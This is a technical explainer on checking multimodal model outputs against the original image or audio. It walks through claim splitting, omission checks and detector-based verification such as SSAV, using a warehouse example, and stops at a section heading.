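# Checking multimodal model outputs against the original image or audio before they are used

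## What a verification layer does and where it sits

A multimodal AI model takes in images, video or sound as well as text, and usually answers in text. Its answers sometimes contain errors, such as describing an object that is not in the picture, quoting a sentence nobody spoke, or attributing a remark to the wrong person. A verification layer is a component that checks the model's output against the original input before anything acts on it. The model being checked is called the generator, and the model or algorithm that checks it is called the verifier.

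In an invented example, a camera with microphones records a short clip in a warehouse, and the generator turns the clip into a report: "A worker in a yellow vest stands beside a forklift. Ana says: stop belt two." A control program reads the report and applies two rules. If a person stands next to a forklift, the program limits the forklift's speed. If a shift supervisor orders a belt stopped, the program cuts the power to that belt. Ana is a shift supervisor, so the program does both.

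Suppose one part of the report is false. If Ana said "stop belt ten", belt two stops unnecessarily while belt ten, which may have caught somebody's sleeve, keeps running. If the voice belonged to a visiting driver, the program acted on an order from someone with no authority over the belts. If the "forklift" was a stack of pallets, a truck somewhere else slows down for no reason. The report reads as well with any of these errors as it would without them. If the report leaves out a second worker, the problem is different, because the layer has no statement to test.

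### How pixels and sound become words

In a common design, a neural network called an image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A further component converts these lists into tokens, the units in which a language model takes its input. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSCAN*, a paper on detecting false answers about images, express this as a product of probabilities, which written out is:

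p(a | I, q) = p(a₁ | I, q) × p(a₂ | a₁, I, q) × p(a₃ | a₁, a₂, I, q) × …

Here I is the image, q is the question, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer a. Each new token depends on both the image and the words already written. For example, after "a worker in a yellow", the word "vest" is likely regardless of what the image shows.

The picture also reaches the language model in reduced form. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) examined open models including LLaVA-1.5, which works from an image 336 pixels across, and InstructBLIP, which condenses a 224-pixel image into 32 tokens. When a camera frame 1,920 pixels wide is scaled down to 336, a vest 60 pixels wide shrinks to about 10. Sound loses detail too. According to *Audio understanding*, a page in Google's Gemini documentation, the system downsamples audio to 16 Kbps, represents each second with 32 tokens and merges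 all channels into one, which discards any clue about which microphone was nearer the speaker. For video, Google takes one frame per second by default, which misses split-second changes, as the trade publication PPC Land points out. A hand signal that lasts half a second has an even chance of falling between two frames.

Where the picture is unclear, learned associations fill the gap, and sometimes they prevail over a clear picture as well. Vankadaru and DuTell measured this with images that contradict what a model expects, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder where a parrot would be usual. They kept only the cases in which a model, given no image, chose the expected answer. On their main set, eleven open models then gave the answer that the image supports in 64% to 82% of cases. Two things moved the result, and the researchers fitted them in one equation:

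log-odds of the image's answer = a·log τ − b·π + c

The clarity of the image, τ, falls with blur or noise. The strength of the expectation, π, is how far the model prefers the expected answer without an image. The weights a and b were reliably positive on ten of the eleven models. The two effects added up without detectable interaction, so a clearer image helps whether the expectation is weak or strong.

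Newer commercial models do better. With a clear image, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the answer that matched the image in 90% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 92% and Gemini 4 Argon in 95%. Under the strongest blur, the figures fell to 76%, 84% and 91%. These percentages exclude replies that matched neither answer, and people made the test pictures to be odd, so the results can't be used to estimate the error rate on ordinary footage. They are still relevant to a warehouse camera with a dirty lens, because the camera is there to record unusual events.

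The problem also occurs with sound. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026) tests models by muting, swapping or shifting the audio track, and describes video models that rely on visual shortcuts instead of checking the sound. Such a model might report a warning beep because the picture shows a reversing forklift. Even a correct answer may depend little on the details of the input. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) removed 75% of the image tokens at random, and accuracy hardly changed on POPE, a standard test of whether models report objects that are not in the picture.

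The best models of late 2026 still make some of these errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each. The researchers had picked questions that some earlier model got wrong, so the test is harder than everyday use. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The largest group, 31%, concerned position, direction or path, as in "beside a forklift", followed by miscounted objects at 23%.

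Models often give wrong answers without signaling doubt. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 7% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and Anthropic's on 39%. Longer reasoning also does little to improve perception. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort, its score for consistent answers rose by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but only 3.1 points on vision tasks. Examining the input again in a separate step is a more promising use of the time.

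### The stages of the layer

The work runs in this order:

1. Keep the raw input, meaning the image, video or audio as the device captured it. For the warehouse this is the clip at its full frame rate with every audio channel, since the generator may have worked from a thinned copy.
2. Split the output into claims. A claim is one statement that a checker can judge true or false by itself. The warehouse report contains six: there is a worker; the worker wears a yellow vest; there is a forklift; the worker stands beside it; somebody says "stop belt two"; the speaker is Ana.
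3. Choose a check for each claim. A detector can search the frames for a forklift, but the order to stop the belt needs a check on the sound, and the name needs a comparison of voices.
4. Score each claim by how well the raw input supports it. Where possible the check also supplies grounding, which ties the claim to the image region or stretch of audio that supports it.
5. Decide, by comparing the score with a threshold, whether to treat the claim as supported or unsupported, or to abstain: to return "cannot tell" and pass the claim to a stronger check or a person.
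6. Pass the output on, edit it or hold it back.

The last step depends on the claim. The report is still usable without the words "in a yellow vest", but without "Ana" it doesn't identify who gave the order, so the control program should not receive it as a supervisor's instruction.

*OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) implements the middle steps of this sequence. A language model splits the text into claims. For images, an object detector tests claims that something is present, and a panel of three multimodal models votes on the rest. Another language model weighs the votes and the evidence and gives the final label. A smaller trained verifier can run before the panel. It labels each claim "supported", "unsupported" or "abstain", and the claim goes to the panel if the verifier's confidence is 85% or lower.

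The same paper defines a hallucination as a claim that the input contradicts or does not support. A true statement can therefore be a hallucination. Ana may well have a radio in her pocket, but mentioning it in a report is a hallucination if the radio cannot be seen or heard in the clip.

### Three places to put the checks

Some methods correct the output while the model is still generating it. *FADE* (2026) found that the attention parts of the network gather evidence from the image, while the feed-forward parts in some middle layers add language associations that can override it. Its method weakens the output of those feed-forward parts and needs no retraining. In a related approach, Vankadaru and DuTell amplified twenty attention heads that carry evidence from the image into the answer. This reversed 12% to 33% of the answers in which expectation had overridden the image, but on a second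 set of images it did better than amplifying randomly chosen heads on only five of nine models.

A correction may reduce errors, but it doesn't give the control program a verdict on any claim. By contrast, FaithSCAN uses a small trained network to label the answer as faithful to the image or not, without a second run. The network bases this label on the generator's internal signals, including its uncertainty about each token. Both kinds of method need access to the generator's internals, which customers normally lack when they use a closed model through a vendor's interface.

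Checks after generation work with any generator, because they need only the finished text and the raw input. *INSIGHT* (2025), a system that explains signs of artificial generation in images, runs its "verification layer" at this stage. A vision-language model receives the original image, the suspected flaw and the written explanation, and judges whether the flaw is there before the finding reaches the user. Tong and colleagues object that external checks of this type use a lot of computing and let errors from their auxiliary models into the verdict. Yang and colleagues report that their full system takes about 15 seconds per sample, or about 6 when the small verifier runs first.

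The third place is just before an action, where the layer looks at what the control program is about to do and tests only the claims that action depends on. Before the program cuts the power to belt two, for example, the layer checks the words, the number and the speaker, but not the colour of the vest. A check at this point can be stricter because it covers less, and it also covers text that another program has rewritten since the generator produced it. However, it delays the action. Fifteen seconds is a long time when somebody's sleeve is in a belt, so a plant might sensibly let every stop order through at once and hold only the order to restart. A builder can use more than one of these placements.

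### Raw input and derived text

A caption or transcript is derived text, meaning a model has already interpreted the input to produce it. Checking against derived text takes less work than checking against the original image or recording, but is less reliable. Suppose one model transcribes the warehouse clip and a second writes the report from the transcript. Ana said "stop belt ten", but the transcript has "two" instead of "ten". A verifier that compares the report with the transcript will find that they match and pass the order. This check usefully tests whether the second model copied the transcript faithfully, but catching the first model's error requires checking the recording.

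A builder can unintentionally set up a verifier that judges claims about speech from text alone, even when the caller supplies the whole video. This could happen in the "agentic" video mode that Google offers for several Gemini models, where the model loads the segments it needs and may consult a transcript.

A verifier that receives the original image or audio still has to interpret it, and can get it wrong. INSIGHT gives the original image to its judge, which it names as LLaVA-7B. In Vankadaru and DuTell's tests, the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 followed the image in only 73% of conflicts. A second model may also repeat the first one's mistake. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found that on visual tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80% failed for the same reason.

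### Recall, false alarms and AUC

Two rates describe how well a verifier performs at a given threshold. Recall is the share of false claims it catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true claims it wrongly flags. The counts below apply the rates that Yang and colleagues' system reached on image descriptions to a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 100 of them false.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
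|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 81 | 19 | 100 |
| True claims | 153 | 747 | 900 |

Recall is 81% (81 of 100 false claims), and the false-alarm rate is 17% (153 of 900 true claims). The same system did worse on descriptions of audio, with a recall of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 27%. Of the 234 claims the verifier flags in the table, only 81, about a third, are false. True claims outnumber false ones nine to one here, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces most of the flags. As the generator becomes more accurate, the share of flagged claims that are false falls further.

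A stricter threshold catches more false claims but also flags more true ones. AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the verifier gives a randomly chosen false claim a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two false claims have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three true claims have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The false claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 83%. Chance gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. By this measure, image clarity and strength of expectation are poor warnings for any single answer, because Vankadaru and DuTell's equation predicts which way a model will decide with an AUC of only 60% to 71%.

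### What a match with the input leaves open

A verifier compares a claim with a file. If someone has staged the scene, replayed last week's clip or altered the recording, even a careful check will confirm claims about events that did not happen or that happened at another time. Showing that the input is authentic requires other evidence, such as a secure record of which camera produced the file and when.

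The layer does not establish facts beyond the recording. It can support the claim that somebody says "stop belt two", but it cannot check whether belt two is jammed or whether Ana had the right belt in mind. It also cannot confirm that nobody else is near the forklift if the camera covers only one side of the vehicle. Identifying the speaker as Ana requires an earlier sample of her voice, and that check is only as reliable as the warehouse's assurance that the sample is hers.

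## Splitting the output into claims that can be checked

The warehouse report is only two sentences long, but it makes claims of five types, and each type needs its own check.

| | Claim | Type | Depends on | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is a worker | Object | – | Search the frames for a person |
| 2 | The worker wears a yellow vest | Attribute | 1 | Examine the part of the frame that shows the worker |
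| 3 | There is a forklift | Object | – | Search the frames for a forklift |
| 4 | The worker stands beside the forklift | Position | 1, 3 | Compare the two locations in the same frame |
| 5 | Somebody says "stop belt two" | Words spoken | – | Compare the quoted words with the recording |
| 6 | The person who says it is Ana | Speaker | 5 | Compare the voice in that stretch of sound with a sample of Ana's |

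The rule that limits the forklift's speed depends on claims 1, 3 and 4. A wrong vest colour shouldn't block the rule, but it would if the whole first sentence received a single verdict. Splitting also reveals words that a check can't fully confirm. For example, a detector can find a person but can't tell whether that person is a worker or a visiting driver in a borrowed vest.

Researchers sort errors in similar ways. Yang and colleagues, who built OmniHallu, use four types for errors in pictures, video and sound: objects, attributes, relations and events. An event error is an invented action or a wrong order of actions. *ZINA*, a method by Wada, Matsuda and colleagues for finding and correcting errors in image descriptions, uses six types: the first three of these, plus numbers, text visible in the scene, and names of people and places. In descriptions by GPT-4o, an older model, 35% of the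 errors concerned attributes, 30% objects and only 8% relations. But relations, such as "beside the forklift", are the hardest type to check. OmniHallu did worst on them and best on objects.

Neither scheme has a type for who spoke. *DiaDem* (2026), which covers dialogue in video captions, scores the words and the speaker separately. The warehouse needs the same separation, because a model can quote "stop belt two" exactly but attribute it to the wrong person.

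### Split, verify and combine

OmniHallu, published in September 2026, uses GPT-4.1 to split the text into claims. On average, an image description yields 4.2 claims, a video description 5.6 and an audio description 3.5.

The check then depends on the medium and the type of claim. OmniHallu uses the object detector and the panel for images, and has separate procedures for video and sound. For video, GPT-4.1 first turns each claim into a question, so that the panel can look for evidence in particular frames. "The worker stands beside the forklift" might become "Where is the worker standing while the forklift is in view?" For audio, three audio-capable models judge every claim. In every case, GPT-5.2 gives the final label and a written reason. The audio test clips came from collections of captioned sounds such as AudioCaps, so the results don't show how well the system would handle exact quotations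 or speakers' names.

Yang and colleagues compared the automatically split claims with claims that people had written for 300 samples. They measured coverage, the share of the human-written claims that also appeared in the automatic list. They also ran the system without the splitting step.

| Input | Coverage | Macro F1 with splitting | Macro F1 without splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.96 | 83.0 | 75.0 |
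| Video | 0.92 | 77.1 | 70.1 |
| Audio | 0.89 | 74.1 | 67.1 |

Macro F1 combines several error rates in one number. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are false, and F1 is a mean of precision and recall that stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On image descriptions, OmniHallu had a precision of 84.7% and a recall of 81.3% for false claims, which gives an F1 of 83.0. Its F1 for true claims was 82.9. Macro F1 is the average of the two, so a verifier can't score well by flagging every claim or none.

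Removing the splitting lowered scores by 6.6 to 7.9 points across the paper's six tasks, three of which check generated pictures, video or sound against a prompt. Removing the panel vote lowered them by 4.5 to 5.3 points. These results show that splitting helps, which is a weaker claim than Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the quality of the splitting is the main bottleneck. The experiment compared splitting with no splitting, and a single verdict on a description that mixes true and false claims is bound to be wrong about some of them. How much a better splitter would improve the scores is still unknown.

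The coverage figures show a direct loss, because the layer never checks claims that the splitter drops. Suppose the splitter misses 11 of every 100 claims in an audio description, and misses false claims as often as true ones. A verifier that catches 72% of the false claims it receives will catch only 64% of the false claims in the description.

### Mentions that are not claims

Some parts of a description contain no claim that can be checked. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026), a study of how models explain their safety verdicts on memes, filters these out with an existing pipeline called FaithScore. A language model labels each part of a sentence as descriptive or analytical, then extracts facts only from the descriptive parts. *IntroConformal* (2026) instructs the splitter to leave out remarks such as "a majestic sight".

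Phrases that name an object without claiming it is in the picture are easier to get wrong. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, call these mentions non-assertive. For example, "a bench for people to sit on" asserts that a bench is present, but not that people are. The paper distinguishes four kinds, shown here with invented warehouse examples.

| Kind | Example from the paper | In the warehouse | What the layer should check |
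|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "a bench for people to sit on" | "a lane for forklifts" | There is a lane |
| Depictive | "a painting of a ship" | "a sign with a picture of a forklift" | There is a sign, and it shows a forklift |
| Negation | "no cars are visible" | "nobody else is near the forklift" | The area around the forklift is empty |
| Hedged | "possibly a remote control" | "possibly a second worker" | Depends on how the program uses the report |

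NAME-Bench contains 25,497 object mentions from captions that five open models wrote for photographs. GPT-4o read each caption without the image and judged whether the caption said the object was there. Existing annotations showed whether the object was in the photograph. Two people relabelled 250 of the mentions, and on average they agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of them.

The researchers then tested twelve hallucination detectors, most of which use the captioning model's internal signals, such as its attention to the image. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 10% of the objects that captions correctly said were present. At that setting, the detectors wrongly flagged between 14% and 80% of mentions that did not assert an object's presence. SVAR, which measures attention to the image, flagged 97% to 100% of negations, probably because when a caption correctly says there are no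 cars, the image contains no car for the model to attend to.

These mistakes matter more as models improve. LLaVA-1.5, the oldest of the five models, hallucinated 28.2% of the objects it asserted, while the four newer ones hallucinated 5.7% to 8.9%. The newer models also produce more non-assertive mentions, in which the caption hedges, denies that an object is present, or describes a picture within the picture. Per 1,000 object mentions, LLaVA-1.5 produces about 278 hallucinations and 13 non-assertive mentions, while LLaVA-OneVision-2 produces about 54 hallucinations and 44 non-assertive mentions. A detector called Lookback Lens catches 71% of the hallucinations in LLaVA-OneVision-2's captions but also flags 80% of the non-assertive mentions. It therefore correctly flags about 39 hallucinations and wrongly flags about 35 non-assertive mentions, along with about 90 objects that the caption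 asserts and the image contains.

Hsu and colleagues retrained the detectors with non-assertive mentions added as examples not to flag. For LLaVA-1.5, about 100 examples reduced the wrong flags to between 4% and 6%. For the newer models, reaching 5% to 10% took five to ten times as much data, and the detectors then missed more real hallucinations. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, Lookback Lens's recall fell from 64% to 51%. Hedged and depictive mentions each needed their own examples, since training on the other kinds carried over poorly.

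A text filter in front of the detector worked better for detectors with no training stage. It caught 62% to 69% of non-assertive mentions, but on the newer models it also let through 2% to 4% of the hallucinations.

Both remedies seem to fall short because newer models use recognisable wording when they mention an absent object, whether or not they claim it is there. One detector flagged 73% to 83% of the newer models' hedged mentions when the object was absent, compared with 43% to 47% when it was present. On LLaVA-1.5 the two rates were almost equal. Retraining worked much more evenly when all five models read LLaVA-1.5's captions instead of their own, which also suggests that the wording is the cause. The study covers only 80 kinds of everyday object and one captioning prompt, so the exact rates may not apply to a warehouse.

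A layer that works on finished text can also have the splitter decide what each phrase asserts. The wording of the splitter's instructions matters. THRONE, an existing measure of hallucination, prompts language models to judge whether a caption implies that an object is present. It handles most negations correctly, but still counts 58% to 66% of depicted objects as claims. The splitter also needs to recognise quotations. The quotation "Stop belt two" mentions a belt without asserting that it is in view, so a visual search for it would produce a false alarm.

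Researchers treat hedges in opposite ways. NAME-Bench doesn't count "possibly a second worker" as a claim, while *IntroConformal* instructs the model to turn it into "there is a second worker". For a program that protects people from forklifts, it seems safer to check the claim and keep "possibly" attached to it. Nobody looks for the second worker if the layer discards the whole phrase, and the program receives a guess as a fact if the layer discards only the hedge.

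### What splitting can break

Suppose the clip shows one worker in a yellow vest by the door and another without a vest beside the forklift. "There is a worker", "a worker wears a yellow vest" and "a worker stands beside a forklift" are all true, but the report's first sentence is false because it puts the worker in the vest beside the forklift. The same can happen with sound. If Ana speaks in the clip but the driver says "stop belt two", then "Ana speaks" and "somebody says 'stop belt two'" are both true, but it is false that Ana gave the order.

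The claims therefore have to stay tied to the same person, object or stretch of sound. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026), a method for judging statements about images, tells the splitter to use as few claims as possible and to keep a clause whole if splitting would distort its meaning. One of its checking prompts also presents the claims together as connected parts of one statement. The more the layer keeps together, though, the less precisely it can locate an error.

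Another approach records which claims depend on others. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), which checks generated images against their prompts, first asks whether each object exists. Questions about an attribute depend on the object's existence, and questions about a relation depend on the existence of both objects. If the forklift is actually a stack of pallets, the layer can reject "beside the forklift" without running another check. The attribute check in *PInVerify* (2026) uses a cropped image of one candidate object. The model first confirms what the object is and then looks for the attribute, answering "Unsure" if the angle or something in front hides it.

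Dependencies between claims also affect how a builder should count errors. Wada and colleagues point out that a model that invents apples may then invent relations between the apples and other objects. Three rejected claims about the same nonexistent forklift are one mistake by the generator, so a rule such as "reject any report with three false claims" would overstate the problem.

Pronouns can also make claims hard to check. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), a text-only method, splitting a sentence about Albert Einstein produces the claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921". A rule flags the claim because nobody could check it without context, and a repair step replaces "He" with Einstein's name. *DecMetrics* (2025) questions such repairs, since a checker can often infer the reference from context and a wrong replacement adds an error. In the warehouse example, another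 sentence might read "She is holding a radio". The report never states that Ana and the worker in the vest are the same person. If the splitter replaces "She" with "Ana", it turns a claim about something visible into a claim about identity. When the text doesn't make clear whom a pronoun refers to, the splitter should mark it as unresolved.

### What the report leaves out

Even perfect splitting can't reveal an omission. Every claim on the list can pass although the report never mentions a second worker.

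Asking a model whether anything is missing helps very little. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using clinical notes written from consultation transcripts. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error and had language models score them. The eight judge designs ranked the flawed note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar gap with lists of words. A small reviewer model caught 71% of wrong additions and 10% of omissions. Fox and colleagues' explanation is that a judge can compare a false statement with the source, but an omission leaves no text to compare.

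Reversing the direction of the check helped. A model first lists the facts in the source without seeing the note, then looks for each fact in the note. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both are clear improvements, but even the single prompt missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission. The source here was also text, and listing the facts in a video is harder.

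Image descriptions leave out a great deal. *CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested detailed descriptions of 346 images by 13 models. For each image, a language model was given an average of 74 questions, which it answered from the description alone or marked as not covered by the description. Its answers were right about 93% of the time, whichever model had written the description. But it could answer only 36% of the questions from GPT-4o's descriptions, 51% from GPT-5.5's and 74% from Gemini 3.1 Pro's, the highest score. Gemini 3.1 Pro also helped write the questions, which may have favoured it. A description can therefore pass nearly every check on what it contains and still omit a quarter or more of what somebody might ask. These figures don't measure how often something important is missing, because nobody needs all 74 answers.

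A separate completeness check first requires deciding what the report must not leave out. Fox and colleagues found that two models grading the importance of the same details agreed barely more than they would by chance, and that written criteria raised their agreement considerably. The check is useless if it doesn't select which facts matter. A simple version that looked for about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of the complete notes. For the warehouse, the list might include every person near a moving vehicle and every spoken order to stop or restart a belt.

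A model that hasn't seen the report then needs to list those items from the raw input. Huang and colleagues divide each image into regions, including the background, and write questions about each one, which makes it harder to overlook a figure at the edge of the frame. One model may not be enough, since *CCCaption* (2026) found that a list from a single model missed important parts of the images, while lists from several models together covered almost everything.

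Video with sound also needs to be checked across its full length. The captioning system in the *OmniFysics-Captioner Technical Report* (2026) does a final review of the evidence it has gathered. Where it has little evidence, it adds visual checks spread across the timeline and a check of the overall sound. For the warehouse, this review should cover the whole recording, since a shouted order may last less than a second.

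Finally, the layer looks for each inventory item in the report. If the inventory lists two people near the forklift and the report mentions only one, the second person becomes a new claim. The layer should check this claim like any other before it raises an alarm, because the inventory can contain hallucinations too. The inventory can also miss the same things as the report, such as a worker hidden behind the pallets, and the comparison won't detect these omissions.

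## Checking descriptions against regions of the image

The first four claims in the warehouse report concern visible things: a worker, a yellow vest, a forklift, and where the worker stands. To check whether an object is present, a layer can use an open-vocabulary detector, a vision model that takes a phrase such as "forklift" and returns boxes where the object may be, each with a score. It accepts any phrase the generator might use, whereas older detectors recognise only a fixed list of categories.

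Yin and colleagues introduced Woodpecker, an early system of this type, in 2023. A language model picks out the main objects in a finished answer and writes questions about them. A detector checks whether each object is present and how many there are, and a question-answering model uses the image to identify colours and other attributes. The language model then rewrites the answer to match the findings. Chen and colleagues published UNIHD in 2024, which labels individual claims instead of rewriting the text. Its language model chooses a tool for each claim, such as an object detector or a reader for text in the scene, and uses the result to give a verdict and a reason.

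Systems like these inherit the detector's mistakes. A detector's score ranks boxes but is not the probability that the object is there. If the layer searches for a forklift in a picture without one, the detector can still return a box, perhaps around a stack of pallets. A small change in the wording of the search can also raise or lower the score.

### Searching four times for one object

*Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) addresses both problems with a method called SSAV, which searches for each object four times and measures how well the results agree. If the picture contains a forklift, differently worded searches should all find it in the same place. A chance match with pallets or shadows is more likely to move when the wording changes.

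For the forklift, the method works as follows:

1. Search the picture with four phrases: "forklift", "a photo of forklift", "an image containing forklift" and "forklift in the scene". Each phrase goes to the detector separately, and the detector returns its boxes in order of score.
2. Average the top scores from the four searches. This is the semantic score.
3. Take the best box from each search and link any two that overlap enough. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The method links boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5. Two boxes of equal size can differ in position by a third of their width and still reach that value.
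4. Find the largest group of linked boxes and compute three numbers from it: persistence, overlap and dominance.
5. Multiply the three to get a spatial score, then combine it with the semantic score.

The formulas are:

persistence = number of boxes in the largest group / 4

overlap = average IoU over all pairs of boxes in that group

dominance = average over the group of o₁ / (o₁ + o₂)

spatial score = persistence × overlap × dominance

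final score = √(semantic score × spatial score)

If the largest group has only one box, there are no pairs to average, so the method sets the overlap to 0.25. In the dominance formula, o₁ and o₂ are the odds of the best and second-best boxes from the same search, where a score s has odds s / (1 − s). Dominance is 0.5 when the two boxes score equally and approaches 1 when the best box scores far higher. Ren and colleagues write the formula with logarithms, but the result is the same.

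The four searches have the same average score in both of the invented cases below. In the first, three of the four phrases lead to the same spot, and the best box scores 0.50 while the runner-up scores 0.30. In the second, each phrase leads to a different spot, and the runner-up is close behind the best box at 0.40.

| | Boxes agree | Boxes scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
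| Persistence | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Overlap | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Dominance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Spatial score | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Final score | 0.46 | 0.14 |

A check that used only the average detector score would treat the two pictures alike. The geometric mean (the square root of the two scores' product) separates them because a low value for either score pulls the result down, whereas in an ordinary average a high score can make up for a low one. On 1,531 object claims from image captions, the geometric mean distinguished true claims from false ones with an AUC of 84.6%, compared with 81.2% for the ordinary average. Taking the smaller of the two scores worked just as well, so the exact formula matters little as long as both scores have to be high.

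The method then uses the final score in one of two ways. In a caption, it removes the object's name if the score is below a threshold, or replaces the name with something neutral if removing it would break the sentence. For a yes-or-no question, it uses the score to shift the generator's preference towards "yes" or "no" by an adjustable amount. This requires access to the generator's internal scores for the two answers, so the caption version suits a verification layer better.

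### What SSAV gained and lost

Ren and colleagues tested SSAV on captions and on POPE, the yes-or-no test of whether objects are present. POPE has three versions that differ in the absent objects they ask about. The random version picks them at random, the popular version picks common objects, and the adversarial version picks objects that often appear together with those in the picture. The results for one generator, LLaVA-1.5-7B, were:

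| | Without SSAV | With SSAV |
|---|---|---|
| Captions with at least one false object | 49.4% | 32.8% |
| False objects among all objects mentioned | 13.8% | 8.2% |
| Accuracy, adversarial questions | 79.91% | 83.08% |
| Accuracy, popular questions | 84.76% | 86.57% |
| Accuracy, random questions | 90.33% | 88.54% |

SSAV improved results where learned associations mislead the generator. In one example, the generator added a bench to a scene of zebras and trees, and SSAV removed the bench and kept the rest. On the random questions, the generator was already right nine times out of ten, and SSAV lowered its accuracy, probably by changing correct "yes" answers to "no" when the detector found only weak evidence.

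SSAV has a similar drawback on captions, where it also rejected objects that were really there. The captions made 1,569 object claims, of which 373 were clearly false and another 38 were ambiguous. SSAV rejected 464, so at least 53 of the rejected objects were really there. The true number is higher, because many false objects remained in the captions. Deleting the same number of objects at random helped much less, so shorter captions alone don't explain the improvement.

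LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and the other two generators that Ren and colleagues tested are just as old. Hsu and colleagues found that newer models invent far fewer objects, so SSAV would have fewer errors to remove but could still delete about as many true objects. The random questions give an idea of what could happen with a better generator. A builder should therefore measure how many errors and how many true objects SSAV would remove from the output of the generator in use before letting it delete anything.

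Most of the benefit also seems to come from using a detector at all. On one difficult set of questions, accuracy rose from 77.7% to 80.2% with a single search, to 80.5% with the average of four searches, and to 82.0% with the full method. The average of four searches cut the share of captions with a false object to 33.0%, compared with 32.8% for the full method. It is reasonable to start with the simple version and add the comparison of boxes if objects that often occur together cause trouble.

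### Colour, count and position

To check the colour of the vest, the layer can crop the worker from the original frame and ask a vision-language model, because a box around the worker doesn't confirm the colour. The crop preserves detail that the model would lose by shrinking the whole frame. If the model takes images 336 pixels wide, cropping to a region 200 pixels wide makes the 60-pixel vest fill about 100 pixels instead of 10.

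An open question such as "What colour is the vest?" is better than "Is the vest yellow?", because some models strongly favour one answer to yes-or-no questions. In *Seeing is Believing*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave several models a picture and a description and asked whether the description contained a hallucination. LLaVA-OneVision-7B flagged about 99% of the false descriptions, but also about 99% of the true ones. An open question doesn't reveal the expected answer, and a separate step can compare the reply with the claim.

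*V-Loop* (Jin, Liao and Xia, 2026) checks answers about medical images by reversing the question. If the answer is that a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) is in the left upper lung, the method asks which abnormality is in the left upper lung. A reply other than "pneumothorax" counts against the first answer. When a question can't be reversed, such as one about the type of scan, the method rewords it. In the warehouse, "What is the worker beside?" could be reversed to "Who or what is beside the forklift?"

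Reversed questions are a weak check when the generator answers them itself, as it does in V-Loop. The method steers the model towards the parts of the image it used the first time, so a model that used the wrong part is likely to use it again. Across three models and three sets of open-ended questions, the AUC ranged from 60% to 73%. With yes-or-no questions included, it fell as low as 50%, no better than chance.

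Once the layer knows the outline of each object, ordinary code can measure some properties without further questions. Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) tested this on drawn diagrams in *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*. A language model writes a short program from ready-made checks for properties such as colour, size, count, position and alignment. To confirm that a circle has turned blue and doubled in width, the program finds the circle using a segmentation model, which marks the exact pixels of each object, and then checks its colour and size. They compared this with several simpler verifiers that ask a model for a score, and the best F1 of any verifier was 0.815. They point out that a fixed set of checks will never cover every claim. Photographs are also harder to check than clean diagrams, where a blue circle has one shade and sharp edges.

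To check "the worker stands beside the forklift", a program could compare the gap between the bounding boxes around them with the worker's height. But because the image is flat, the boxes can touch even when the worker is ten metres behind the forklift. If the camera looks down on a level floor, the program can also compare the bottom edges of the boxes, because things farther away meet the floor higher up in the frame. If pallets hide the worker's feet, this comparison fails, and the layer should abstain or use a second camera.

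Counting boxes can give the wrong number of people, because two boxes may cover one person or one box may cover two. Asking a model for the number isn't safe either. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly. Even with three tries at each question, the best model solved 27.5% of the counting questions and 69.2% of the colour questions. The researchers had removed the questions that models found easy, so error rates in normal use should be much lower, but the gap between colour and counting is still a good reason to be more careful with counts.

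Whether the person in the vest is a worker or a visitor depends on details elsewhere in the picture. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes an image of several people around a parked aircraft. The open access panels show that they are crew preparing it, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each called them visitors on all three attempts. Finding the people would not have corrected that answer, nor would checking a crop that left out the panels. If a rule depends on somebody's role, the layer needs a wider view or another source, such as a staff badge or a rota.

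### Outlining the described thing or rejecting it

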